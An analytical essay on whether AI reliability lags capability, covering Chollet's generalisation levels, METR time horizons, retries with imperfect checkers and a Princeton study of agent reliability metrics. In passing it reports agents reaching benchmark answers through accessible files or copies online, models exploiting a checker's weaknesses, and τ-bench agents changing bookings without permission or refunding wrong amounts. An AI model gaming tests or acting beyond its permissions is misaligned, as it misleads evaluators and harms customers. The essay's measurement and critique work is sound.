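| Level | What the system can handle | Chollet's examples |
|---|---|---|
| No generalisation | Nothing that is new to it or its developers | A sorting program with a proof that it is correct |
| Local generalisation, or "robustness" | New examples of a known task | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
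| Broad generalisation, or "flexibility" | Unforeseen situations within a broad field | A car that can drive anywhere; a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme generalisation | Entirely new tasks in many fields | Humans |

Chollet calls the human range of extreme generalisation "generality". He uses "robustness" much more narrowly than Marcus does, to cover variations that developers can anticipate within a known task, such as a cat in a new pose. Marcus's robust AI is closer to Chollet's broad level or beyond, as is NIST's definition of robustness, which includes unanticipated uses. The two men therefore disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. A system could be extremely robust in Chollet's sense without having general intelligence as either man understands it.

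This settles one question. Reliability isn't *sufficient* for general intelligence, since the sorting program never fails and is on the bottom level.

Whether general intelligence requires robustness depends on what robustness means. Chollet's levels concern how new a situation is, and he doesn't specify how often a system has to succeed at each level. A system that handled entirely new tasks 70 per cent of the time might therefore rank above one that handled familiar tasks 99.99 per cent of the time. There must be some minimum, because a system that solves one new problem in a thousand by luck hasn't shown an ability. But the definition doesn't set that minimum at 99.9 per cent, let alone 99.999. People are Chollet's only example of the highest level, and they often make careless mistakes. Hospitals have nurses check each other's dose calculations for this reason, but nobody concludes from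 a wrong dose that the nurse lacks general intelligence.

The case for treating robustness as part of intelligence is strong if robustness means coping with change, but weak if it means a very low failure rate. Marcus combines the two meanings in his writing. His school bus example is about an unfamiliar situation. His complaint in May 2026 that a measure of AI progress required only 50 per cent success was about the failure rate, which is more relevant to whether a product is fit for use than to intelligence.

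Chollet's scale has held up better than his 2019 judgement of where AI stood on it. He wrote that even the most advanced systems arguably hadn't reached the broad level. Today's coding agents work on programs that the agents' developers have never seen, which looks like broad generalisation, at least within software. It is still hard to tell how much of this is real adaptation and how much comes from vast training data, and his definition of intelligence depends on that distinction.

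### How reliable people are

People may make careless mistakes, but they very rarely make fatal ones. In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), Alyssa Vance argued that this was why self-driving cars had progressed so much more slowly than AI for text and images. Driving requires AI to match people's worst-case performance, she argued, whereas benchmarks measure average-case performance. For example, the best models reached about 99.9 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. The test couldn't measure much beyond that, because it had only 10,000 images and a handful were ambiguous.

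Vance estimated drivers' reliability from the US road death rate, about one death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one decision in 10 billion is fatal, which is ten nines of reliability. The best comparison she had for AI was a text generator from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that was about 99.997 per cent reliable, or one failure in 33,000. By this estimate, human drivers were about five orders of magnitude more reliable.

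She called her numbers rough, and readers of the post raised several objections. One was that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most bad decisions with a later one. But even if only one decision every ten miles could kill someone, drivers would still get 9,999,999 in 10 million right, an error rate about 300 times lower than the text generator's.

The comparison's bigger problem is that it counts deaths for people and errors for AI. If one serious driving mistake in a thousand kills somebody, drivers would make a serious mistake in one of every 10,000 of those dangerous decisions, which is worse than the text generator's rate. The five orders of magnitude therefore depend heavily on what counts as a failure.

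Much of people's reliability comes from limiting the damage of their mistakes. As some of Vance's readers pointed out, drivers slow down when they see something they don't understand, and engineers have spent a century designing roads and cars around human errors. Human reliability is therefore partly a result of engineering, which fits the Princeton researchers' case for bounded severity. But drivers also have to recognise that something is strange before they slow down for it, so reliability on the road seems to come from both engineering and understanding.

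Companies can also make a product reliable by giving the AI less to do. Vance had worked on an AI system for McDonald's drive-throughs in which the language model wasn't allowed to generate any text and people approved every line of dialogue in advance. She still expected future AI to become as reliable as humans, so she didn't treat the current gap as proof that AI lacks understanding.

### What driverless cars imply about AGI

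Driverless cars are the basis of a popular argument against expecting AGI soon. Most adults learn to drive, and driving is much narrower than the full range of human work, so any AGI should be able to learn it. Yet companies have spent well over a decade on driverless cars and haven't reached Level 5 autonomy, the ability to drive wherever and whenever a typical person could. If AI can't yet do this, the argument goes, it must be far from doing everything else.

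The argument is stronger against the claim that AGI has arrived than against the claim that it is near. Showing that AGI is far off requires also assuming that AI will master tasks in roughly the order that people find them easy. That assumption has failed badly. Anyone who relied on it in 2022 would have expected AI to drive everywhere long before it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The usual reply is that driving has an exceptionally high safety standard. A programmer who catches a coding agent's mistake can try again, which isn't possible after a car crash. Slow progress on driving might then reflect the harm a failure can do, and be only weak evidence of how intelligent AI is.

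This reply explains a lot, but people meet the same safety standard after a few months of lessons, and they can then drive in a city they have never visited. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so the standard can be met, and Vance's 2022 remark that Google's project still hadn't deployed at scale is out of date. The remaining limit is largely on where the cars can go. The cars may be unable to cope with unfamiliar places, which would be a lack of flexibility in Chollet's sense, or their operators may be cautious and want to confirm city by city that they can. A count of cities can't distinguish these explanations. A better test would be how much a car's performance drops on its first day in a new city, before engineers have adapted anything.

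Even a poor result in that test would be better evidence about driving systems than about AI in general. Vance noted that self-driving cars in 2022 used several models inside a larger engineered framework, unlike a language model trained as a single system. Weaknesses in one design may therefore not appear in the other.

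## The view that general capability can come before reliability

Some researchers and forecasters track AI progress by what systems can do some of the time. They argue that partial success shows what is becoming possible, and that anyone who waited for a 99.9 per cent success rate would notice most new abilities late. They don't claim that an agent that fails half its tasks is ready to work unsupervised.

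The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives practical reasons for not reporting a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

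David Rein, a METR researcher, gives a more positive reason for this view in an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. He isn't sure which level of reliability matters most, and thinks there is even a case for measuring at a 10 per cent success rate. He calls lower reliability "a leading indicator of progress", but says the length of tasks a model can complete with high reliability is a better guide to how people can use it day to day.

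The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, counts successes in a similar way. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) looked at 19 software tasks that METR estimates would take a person more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them "at least some of the time" and four reliably. She concluded that her January forecast for the year was already much too conservative. Someone choosing a product would care more about the four tasks it solved reliably. The count of 14 is generous because METR normally runs each task six times, and a model that succeeds in 10 per cent of runs has a 47 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in six.

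The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's trend "the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation" in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But the group's forecast of when AI could replace a leading company's software engineers uses the 80 per cent horizon rather than the 50 per cent one. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated that this horizon would have to reach one year, down from his earlier estimate of three. The group therefore expects reliability to matter, but doesn't expect it to come before general capability.

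### From occasional to dependable success

Rein's main argument is about how companies train models with reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the model learns nothing from a task it never solves. Over 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.9 per cent if each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, but only 6 per cent if each has a 0.1 per cent chance. Rein expects that once companies have enough successes to reward, they can raise a 10 per cent success rate to 90 per cent, 95 per cent or higher.

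The same arithmetic makes the last gains in reliability harder. Many training methods work by comparing good and bad attempts at the same task, and a model that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time will produce no bad attempt in 94 per cent of such batches. So the mechanism explains progress from 10 to 90 per cent much better than progress from 99 to 99.9 per cent. It also requires a way to recognise and reward success.

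METR's data offer some historical support, since the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates. A reader commenting on the blog post *METR Time Horizons* described the pattern as "today's 50% task is tomorrow's 80% task". For example, if the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one and both double every four months, a task with a 50 per cent success rate today would have an 80 per cent success rate in eight months.

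That reader was puzzled, however, because the 50 per cent horizon seemed to have pulled ahead of the 80 per cent horizon in early 2026. The method may explain part of the gap. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that most reasonable changes to its statistical model would lower the recent 50 per cent horizons, and often raise the 80 per cent ones. The two trends are also weaker evidence than they look, because METR derives both horizons from a single fitted curve for each AI model. METR is extrapolating when it expects the 99 per cent horizon to follow a similar trend.

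### Repeated attempts with a checker

A system with a low success rate can also reach a high one without further training, if it makes many attempts and there is a way to pick out a correct answer. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, called pass@k or coverage, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, 44 attempts give a 99 per cent chance of at least one correct answer.

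In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model repeated attempts at SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of problems from real software projects. The model solved 15.9 per cent of the problems with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, it solved 56 per cent at least once, compared with 43 per cent for the best single-attempt system of the time.

A perfect checker is hard to build, though. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5 per cent of wrong ones. If 10 per cent of 1,000 attempts are correct, it accepts all 100 correct answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 69 per cent of the 145 accepted answers are right.

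More attempts can't raise this figure, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the general formula. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted (here 0.10), and *s* the chance that it is accepted (0.145). If the system makes *k* attempts and submits one of its accepted answers at random, its chance of submitting a correct answer is (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*), which cannot exceed *a*/*s*.

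| Attempts | Correct answer submitted, perfect checker | Correct answer submitted, checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% |
| 44 | 99% | 69% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 69% |

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a quicker way to calculate the same limit. Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the rate at which the checker accepts right answers, divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Here the odds start at 1 to 9, and the check multiplies them by 1/0.05, or 20. The new odds are 20 to 9, a 69 per cent chance that the answer is right.

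By the same rule, if a model succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the checker can accept only about one wrong answer in 900 if 99 per cent of accepted answers are to be right. For 99.9 per cent, the bottom of the range that the Princeton researchers suggest for high-stakes autonomous work, it can accept only about one in 9,000. Retrying therefore moves most of the reliability problem from the model to the checker. If the model is more capable, the checker can be less strict. At 50 per cent success, it can accept one wrong answer in 99 and 99 per cent of accepted answers will still be right.

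### When attempts fail for a shared reason

The formula for coverage assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. In the worst case, repeated attempts add nothing. Suppose a model averages 10 per cent because it always solves 10 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 90. After 44 attempts at each problem, it will still have solved only those 10.

With the imperfect checker, extra attempts lower the share of accepted answers that are right. After one attempt at each problem, the checker has accepted the 10 right answers and, on average, 4.5 wrong ones, so 69 per cent of accepted answers are right, as before. After 44 attempts, there is a 90 per cent chance for each unsolvable problem that the checker has accepted a wrong answer. The system now submits 10 right answers and about 81 wrong ones, so 11 per cent are right.

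This helps to explain why Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 once they penalized wrong answers that passed. They also showed that resampling can't bring a weak model up to the level of a sufficiently strong one, however much computing power it gets.

Real models fall between the two extremes. Iyengar reports that Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems sampled from MATH, a set of competition questions, 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96 per cent of them. The rates measured for each problem imply only 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The SWE-bench result shows the same pattern. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 15.9 per cent chance of success, 250 attempts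 would have solved practically all of them.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, thinks such clustering is common. In her interview with Rein, she says that a model either always succeeds or always fails on almost all of METR's tasks, so the 50 per cent figure mostly reflects the fraction of tasks within its ability. METR's page reports more mixed results for tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Even with a perfect checker, many more attempts would therefore have raised its success rate on these tasks only from roughly half to about two-thirds, unless it had a very small chance of succeeding on some of the tasks it always failed.

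When failures cluster on particular tasks, retries help less, but this clustering also partly addresses the objection to a 50 per cent success rate. A model that always solves the same half of its tasks resembles System A, the invoice processor that failed only on handwriting. A company could rely on the model for that half if it could tell in advance which tasks those were.

Checkers can share a model's blind spots too, especially when the checker is another AI model. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the errors that the model it checks tends to make. In the data Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark, were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. If each judge had an independent 5 per cent chance of accepting a wrong answer,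 this would happen to fewer than one wrong answer in a million. When a model can see the checker's verdicts and adapt, it may also start to produce answers that exploit the checker's weaknesses. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) tries to control this problem statistically.

### Why mathematics and code benefit most

Proof-checking programs such as Lean, used in formal mathematics, are the closest thing to a perfect checker, and 43 failed proofs use up only computing time. Software tests are less strict, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong in a case nobody tested, but they take little computation and a system can run them thousands of times.

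Tests also let an AI system correct a mistake instead of starting again. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt describes software engineering (SWE) agents that write their own tests for a large program and then keep improving the code until it passes. He thinks AI models often make silly mistakes and have trouble recognising them, but that on these tasks the tests reveal the mistakes and few are critical. He estimated in 2026 that the 50 per cent time horizon for these tasks was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He thought the 90 per cent horizon was much shorter, so even here the tasks that AI systems could complete reliably were much shorter than those they could complete half the time.

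Greenblatt points out that when a task is easy to check, developers can train on it and the agent can check its own work along the way. He thinks the second benefit is large. Performance seems to drop more when an agent loses the ability to check its own work than it does when developers also lose a ready way to grade it.

Other forecasters have treated this as a separate obstacle. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated how long it would take coding agents to progress from projects with tests and clear instructions to projects with no tests and only a vague description. Their median estimates were six and three months at the 2024 pace of progress. A group of professional forecasters estimated 18 months.

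Much work has no easy way to check the result. Cotra reviewed her forecasts again in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI's progress in mathematics was clearly well ahead of what she had expected, but she thought AI was still far from planning a 100-guest wedding by itself, and expected weak reliability and judgement to cause serious problems there. Retries wouldn't help much, because an agent can't book 44 caterers and keep the best one, or replace a bad one after the meal.

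Theoretical research outside formal mathematics is an intermediate case. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a method for economic theory in which one AI model proposes results and another tries to refute them, but an error goes undetected if both models accept the same flawed lemma. Even in formal mathematics, where Lean can check proofs, someone still has to choose among the true results. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) shows that a perfect proof checker can't tell valuable statements from trivial ones.

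### People also fail long, hard tasks

A reliability standard of 99.9 per cent may be unfair for a task that takes a skilled person all day, since some of the experts METR paid to attempt its tasks also failed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore measures the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as those experts. It finds that this length grows much faster than the length measured at a fixed 50 per cent reliability.

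This correction is sensible in principle, but people's failures in a test can exaggerate how unreliable they are at work. Rein explains in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that some participants lacked experience with a particular tool, got bored, or quit early to move on to tasks that might earn them a bonus. He therefore thinks a success is much better evidence of a task's difficulty than a failure is. The same reasoning gives some support to counting an AI system's successes, but less than it does for people, since a model doesn't get bored in the same way.

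The comparison also counts all failures equally. When a participant gives up, the failure is obvious, and an employer can give the task to someone else. A plausible wrong answer from an AI system may do far more harm because people may not notice the error.

### Work that tolerates failed attempts

In research, one success can pay for many failures. Suppose an attempt costs $200 and a success is worth $10,000. If failures are obvious and harmless, the attempts pay for themselves at any success rate above 2 per cent. But if nobody can recognise a failure, and acting on a failed result loses $10,000, the break-even rate is 51 per cent. If the loss is $1 million, the rate is just over 99 per cent.

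So the required success rate depends on how serious and how visible failures are, and much less on how hard the task is. One of the main researchers behind METR's time-horizon work accepts this, writing in a January note for METR (2026) that some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more.

For forecasting, a measure of usefulness may be better than a success rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to estimate how much faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An accurate estimate would already include the time engineers lose to failed attempts and checking. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its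 historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. Mainly because of this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. METR's estimate is uncertain, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It also concerns expert users who can discard bad work, so it is much better evidence about research than about products that work unsupervised.

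### Whether the system has mastered the task

A critic could accept all of this and still object that a system hasn't mastered a task if it can't tell its successes from its failures. A program that typed random characters, with Lean rejecting every invalid proof, would eventually produce a valid one, but nobody would say it understood mathematics.

The usual reply is that the number of attempts matters. There are about 10^170 ways to fill 100 characters from a set of 50 symbols, so random typing would essentially never produce a proof of that length. A model that succeeds one time in ten must owe most of its success to its own ability. People also rely on outside checks and still get credit for their abilities. Programmers run tests, for example, and mathematicians send proofs to referees.

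The reply works only if the accepted answers are correct. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an occasional accepted answer isn't enough evidence of capability when wrong answers can also pass. If the checker accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers, a system that can never do the task still has about a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one answer accepted in 44 attempts. Using several AI judges doesn't solve this by itself, because they may all make the same mistake.

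Where a good checker exists, then, the objection is mostly about the word "mastered". A company with ten candidate programs and a thorough set of tests can end up with one program that works. The objection is right when there is no checker, because recognising a good answer is then part of the task. A client who receives ten draft contracts and can't tell which one is sound can't safely sign any of them. An AI system that could pick out its own sound draft would solve the client's problem even if it still wrote nine bad ones, so confidence that better separates good drafts from bad could help more here than a higher success rate.

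## Whether agents become more reliable as they become more accurate

An agent that makes fewer mistakes will usually give more uniform results, simply because it succeeds more often. To find out whether reliability has improved beyond this effect, researchers have to measure it separately from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues designed twelve metrics to do this and concluded that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. That holds for some kinds of reliability, especially an agent's ability to recognise its own failures. But newer models also succeed on every run at far more tasks than older ones, and the study's consistency score barely reflects this.

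### Success at least once and success every time

Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. Over five attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 per cent. Its chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5) is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. A programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works can rely on pass@5, but an airline whose agent gets the same request from five customers needs a high pass^5.

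The task's outcome consistency, (2*p* − 1)², is 0.6², or 0.36. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

| Chance of success per attempt | Outcome consistency | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0 | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 99.97% | 33% |
| 95% | 0.81 | over 99.99% | 77% |
| 99% | 0.96 | over 99.99% | 95% |

A task the agent usually fails gets the same consistency score as one it usually completes. This is deliberate, because a company can plan around predictable failures, such as System A's failures on handwritten invoices.

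Other researchers count only repeated success. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as the share of tasks that an agent completes on every run, and divides the rest into tasks the agent sometimes completes and tasks it never completes. It also compares versions of an agent task by task, because a new version can start completing some tasks and stop completing others without changing the total.

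### The twelve metrics

Outcome consistency is one of four consistency metrics. The other three compare the types of action an agent takes on different runs, the order of those actions, and the time and money it spends. An agent that spends 50 times as much on one run as on the next is hard to budget for, even if both runs succeed.

The robustness score, min(*A*′/*A*, 1), is accuracy under a disturbance (*A*′) divided by normal accuracy (*A*), capped at 1. The researchers calculate it separately for reworded instructions, changed data formats and failing tools. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewords the instructions as a hurried user might write them, with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation.

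For predictability, each agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 per cent after finishing a task. Princeton University's *Methodology* explains how the researchers then sort the tasks into ten bands of confidence. The calibration score is

1 − Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*y* − *c*|

where *n* is the number of tasks in a band, *N* is the total number of tasks, *y* is the share of the band's tasks that succeeded, and *c* is the agent's average confidence in them. If an agent claims 90 per cent confidence in everything and succeeds 55 per cent of the time, it scores 0.65.

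Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is

1 − (1/*N*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)²

where *c* is now the agent's confidence in a single task and *y* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. A failure at 90 per cent confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, and a success at the same confidence adds only 0.01.

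| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task agree in success or failure |
| Consistency | Types of action | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take the same steps in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether runs use similar time, money and tool calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail |
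| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats change |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
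| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations were when it did break one |

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

### The tests

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that people find fairly easy but that take several steps, such as browsing the web, reading a spreadsheet and running code. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state.

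τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Removing the faulty tasks made almost all the agents look more predictable. An agent that confidently gives a right answer will seem overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online version of the results, describes two corrections to the study. The original consistency formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so a task that an agent completed four times out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Four readers reported the mistake. The researchers also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers during the test, for instance in a file they had permission to open or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The final version of the study fixes both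 problems, which makes consistency figures from earlier versions unusable.

### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues report that outcome consistency remained low and that even the newest models didn't reliably improve on it. Across runs, agents chose the same types of action more consistently than they took them in the same order.

The τ-bench results for three models show what the consistency score leaves out. The accuracy and consistency figures come from Princeton University's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the last three rows are calculated from them.

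| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Tasks completed on every run | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks failed on every run | 16 to 18 | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

(The arithmetic assumes three runs of each task. The paper specifies five, but the published scores don't fit five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5 per cent is 62 successes out of 78, which is three runs of 26 tasks, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives that figure. The consistency scores of all three models fit three runs as well.)

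Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so the table exaggerates the progress of the best models. It also shows how much the answer depends on the definition of reliability. Outcome consistency hardly changed, and the whole difference between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 comes from two tasks. By the stricter-sounding measure, success on every run, GPT-5.5 is at least six times as reliable. A customer would surely prefer the second measure, because an agent that consistently fails a task is no use to them. But the number of tasks with mixed results hardly fell, and for those the airline still can't tell a customer whether the agent will succeed.

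GAIA provides better evidence that consistency doesn't simply follow accuracy. GPT-5.5 got 62.8 per cent of the answers right, up from 33.2 per cent for GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was only slightly higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.58. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the tracker's page on GAIA, lists another agent with an accuracy of 68.5 per cent and a consistency of 0.84. With five runs per task, these scores mean that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on between 42 and 63 per cent of the questions, and the other agent on between 16 and 26 per cent. The two agents are less than six points apart in accuracy, so a company that compared them by accuracy alone would miss the large difference in consistency.

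Rabanser and colleagues also report that small models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. This may be right, but the consistency formula alone would produce some of the same pattern. Claude 3 Haiku got 12.9 per cent of the GAIA questions right, and its consistency of 0.84 equals that of the most accurate agent. Because it failed so often, it couldn't have scored below 0.55, whereas the most accurate agent, at 79.2 per cent, could have scored as low as 0.34. Comparing small and large models of equal accuracy would test the explanation more fairly.

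### Confidence

Calibration improved more clearly than almost anything else in the study. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained newer models to be less overconfident, but can't confirm this because the companies don't publish their training methods.

On τ-bench, calibration scores may instead have risen because the models became more accurate while remaining about as confident as before. Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 had calibration scores of 0.33, 0.73 and 0.89. At the same levels of accuracy, an agent that claimed 88 per cent confidence in every answer would have scored 0.33, 0.72 and 0.92. This explanation fits the paper's calibration charts for τ-bench, which show severe overconfidence in all the agents and modest improvement only in newer Claude models.

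On GAIA, some of the improvement in calibration was real. GPT-5.2 got a third of the questions right, but its average confidence can't have been much above 52 per cent. Claude 3 Haiku got 13 per cent right, and its scores are consistent with an average confidence of about 75 per cent.

Discrimination matters more for a company that wants to automate the easy cases and send the rest to a person. It generally improved on τ-bench, from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, but most models' confidence ratings were still no better than chance at identifying which answers to trust. On GAIA, discrimination didn't noticeably improve, and it got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on GAIA scored 0.57 for discrimination, while GPT-5.2, with less than half its accuracy, scored 0.80.

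This is the study's most important result for autonomous use, because a person would have to check nearly all of the most accurate agent's answers to catch most of its failures. The main limitation is that the researchers measured confidence by asking each agent how confident it was. A review of an earlier draft on the open review site PREreview objected that the question's wording can influence such ratings. Another method, such as having a second model read the whole record of the agent's work, might better separate successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because ordinary customers can't see the models' internal calculations, and a second model adds cost and delay.

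### Faults, rewording and broken rules

Most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or data changed format. Under injected faults, 12 of the 15 kept at least 95 per cent of their accuracy, averaged over the two benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the disturbances agents meet in practice.

The fault test was also milder than its 20 per cent fault rate suggests. The program selected 20 per cent of tool calls for a fault, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried each of these calls up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of recovery. A fault reached the agent only if all three retries failed, which has a probability of 10.5 per cent (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent saw about 2 per cent of all calls fail. In a task with ten tool calls, the agent had about an 80 per cent chance of meeting no fault. High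 scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents handle failing tools well.

Rewording the prompts reduced accuracy more, mainly on GAIA. The most reliable agent overall on that benchmark had a prompt score of 0.77, meaning its accuracy fell from 68.5 per cent to about 53 when the questions were reworded to look hastily typed. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that there are few ways to misread a request in an airline's booking system, whereas a slight misreading on the open web can lead to a completely different search.

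Rule violations fell sharply on τ-bench. A GPT-4o judge checked each conversation for breaches such as changing a booking without permission or failing to verify the customer's identity. It found at least one in 64 per cent of Claude 3 Haiku's runs, 5 per cent of GPT-5.2's and 6 per cent of GPT-5.5's. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The remaining violations were only slightly milder. The judge's ratings count as 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and the average fell from 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.60 for GPT-5.5. An average above 0.5 means the judge rated at least one of GPT-5.5's violations as high. For an airline with 1,000 conversations a day, a 6 per cent violation rate would mean about 60 violations a day. However, the judge makes mistakes, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation.

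### The overall score

In the study's main comparison, the correlation between accuracy and the overall reliability score across the 15 agents is 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But an agent with ten percentage points more accuracy scores only about 0.026 higher on reliability, on average.

Reliability rises only slowly with accuracy, in large part because of how the researchers built the scale. Accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 per cent, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Claude 3 Haiku fails five tasks in six and still scores 0.69, because the scale counts consistent failure as consistency and its robustness ratio compares an agent only with itself. A small rise in the reliability score can therefore accompany a large improvement for users.

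The score also depends too much on accuracy. One of its components, the Brier score, varies with raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. If the imaginary agent that always claims 88 per cent confidence improved from Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on τ-bench to GPT-5.5's, its Brier score would rise from 0.38 to 0.83, even if it became no better at predicting its own failures. The Brier score accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in overall reliability between the four most accurate agents and the four least accurate, while consistency and robustness together account for only about a quarter.

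So the overall score doesn't cleanly separate reliability from accuracy, and "reliability lags behind accuracy" is too simple a summary. The separate metrics are much more informative. The review on PREreview made a related criticism of the equal weights, since a bank would care far more about rule violations than about variable running costs. It also raised the possibility that some metrics overlap, which would count the same quality twice.

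The later *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends most of the same metrics but reports each one separately instead of averaging them, with a minimum that a company sets before testing. This is a better design for products because a high score for steady costs shouldn't make up for sending money to the wrong account.

### How far the results generalise

Two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, are a narrow basis for a conclusion about agents in general. With three runs per task, one τ-bench task changing from mixed to uniform results moves a model's consistency by 0.034, about the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

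The researchers also used one scaffold for each benchmark. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps, and a better one can greatly change the results. The same Princeton group saw this on *HAL*, its general leaderboard for agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, when the group replaced its own scaffold with one based on Claude Code. After that change and some corrections to the grading, the group declared the benchmark solved. A company can add retries, checks and requests for human approval to its own scaffold, so its product's reliability could be quite different from the study's figures. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex next.

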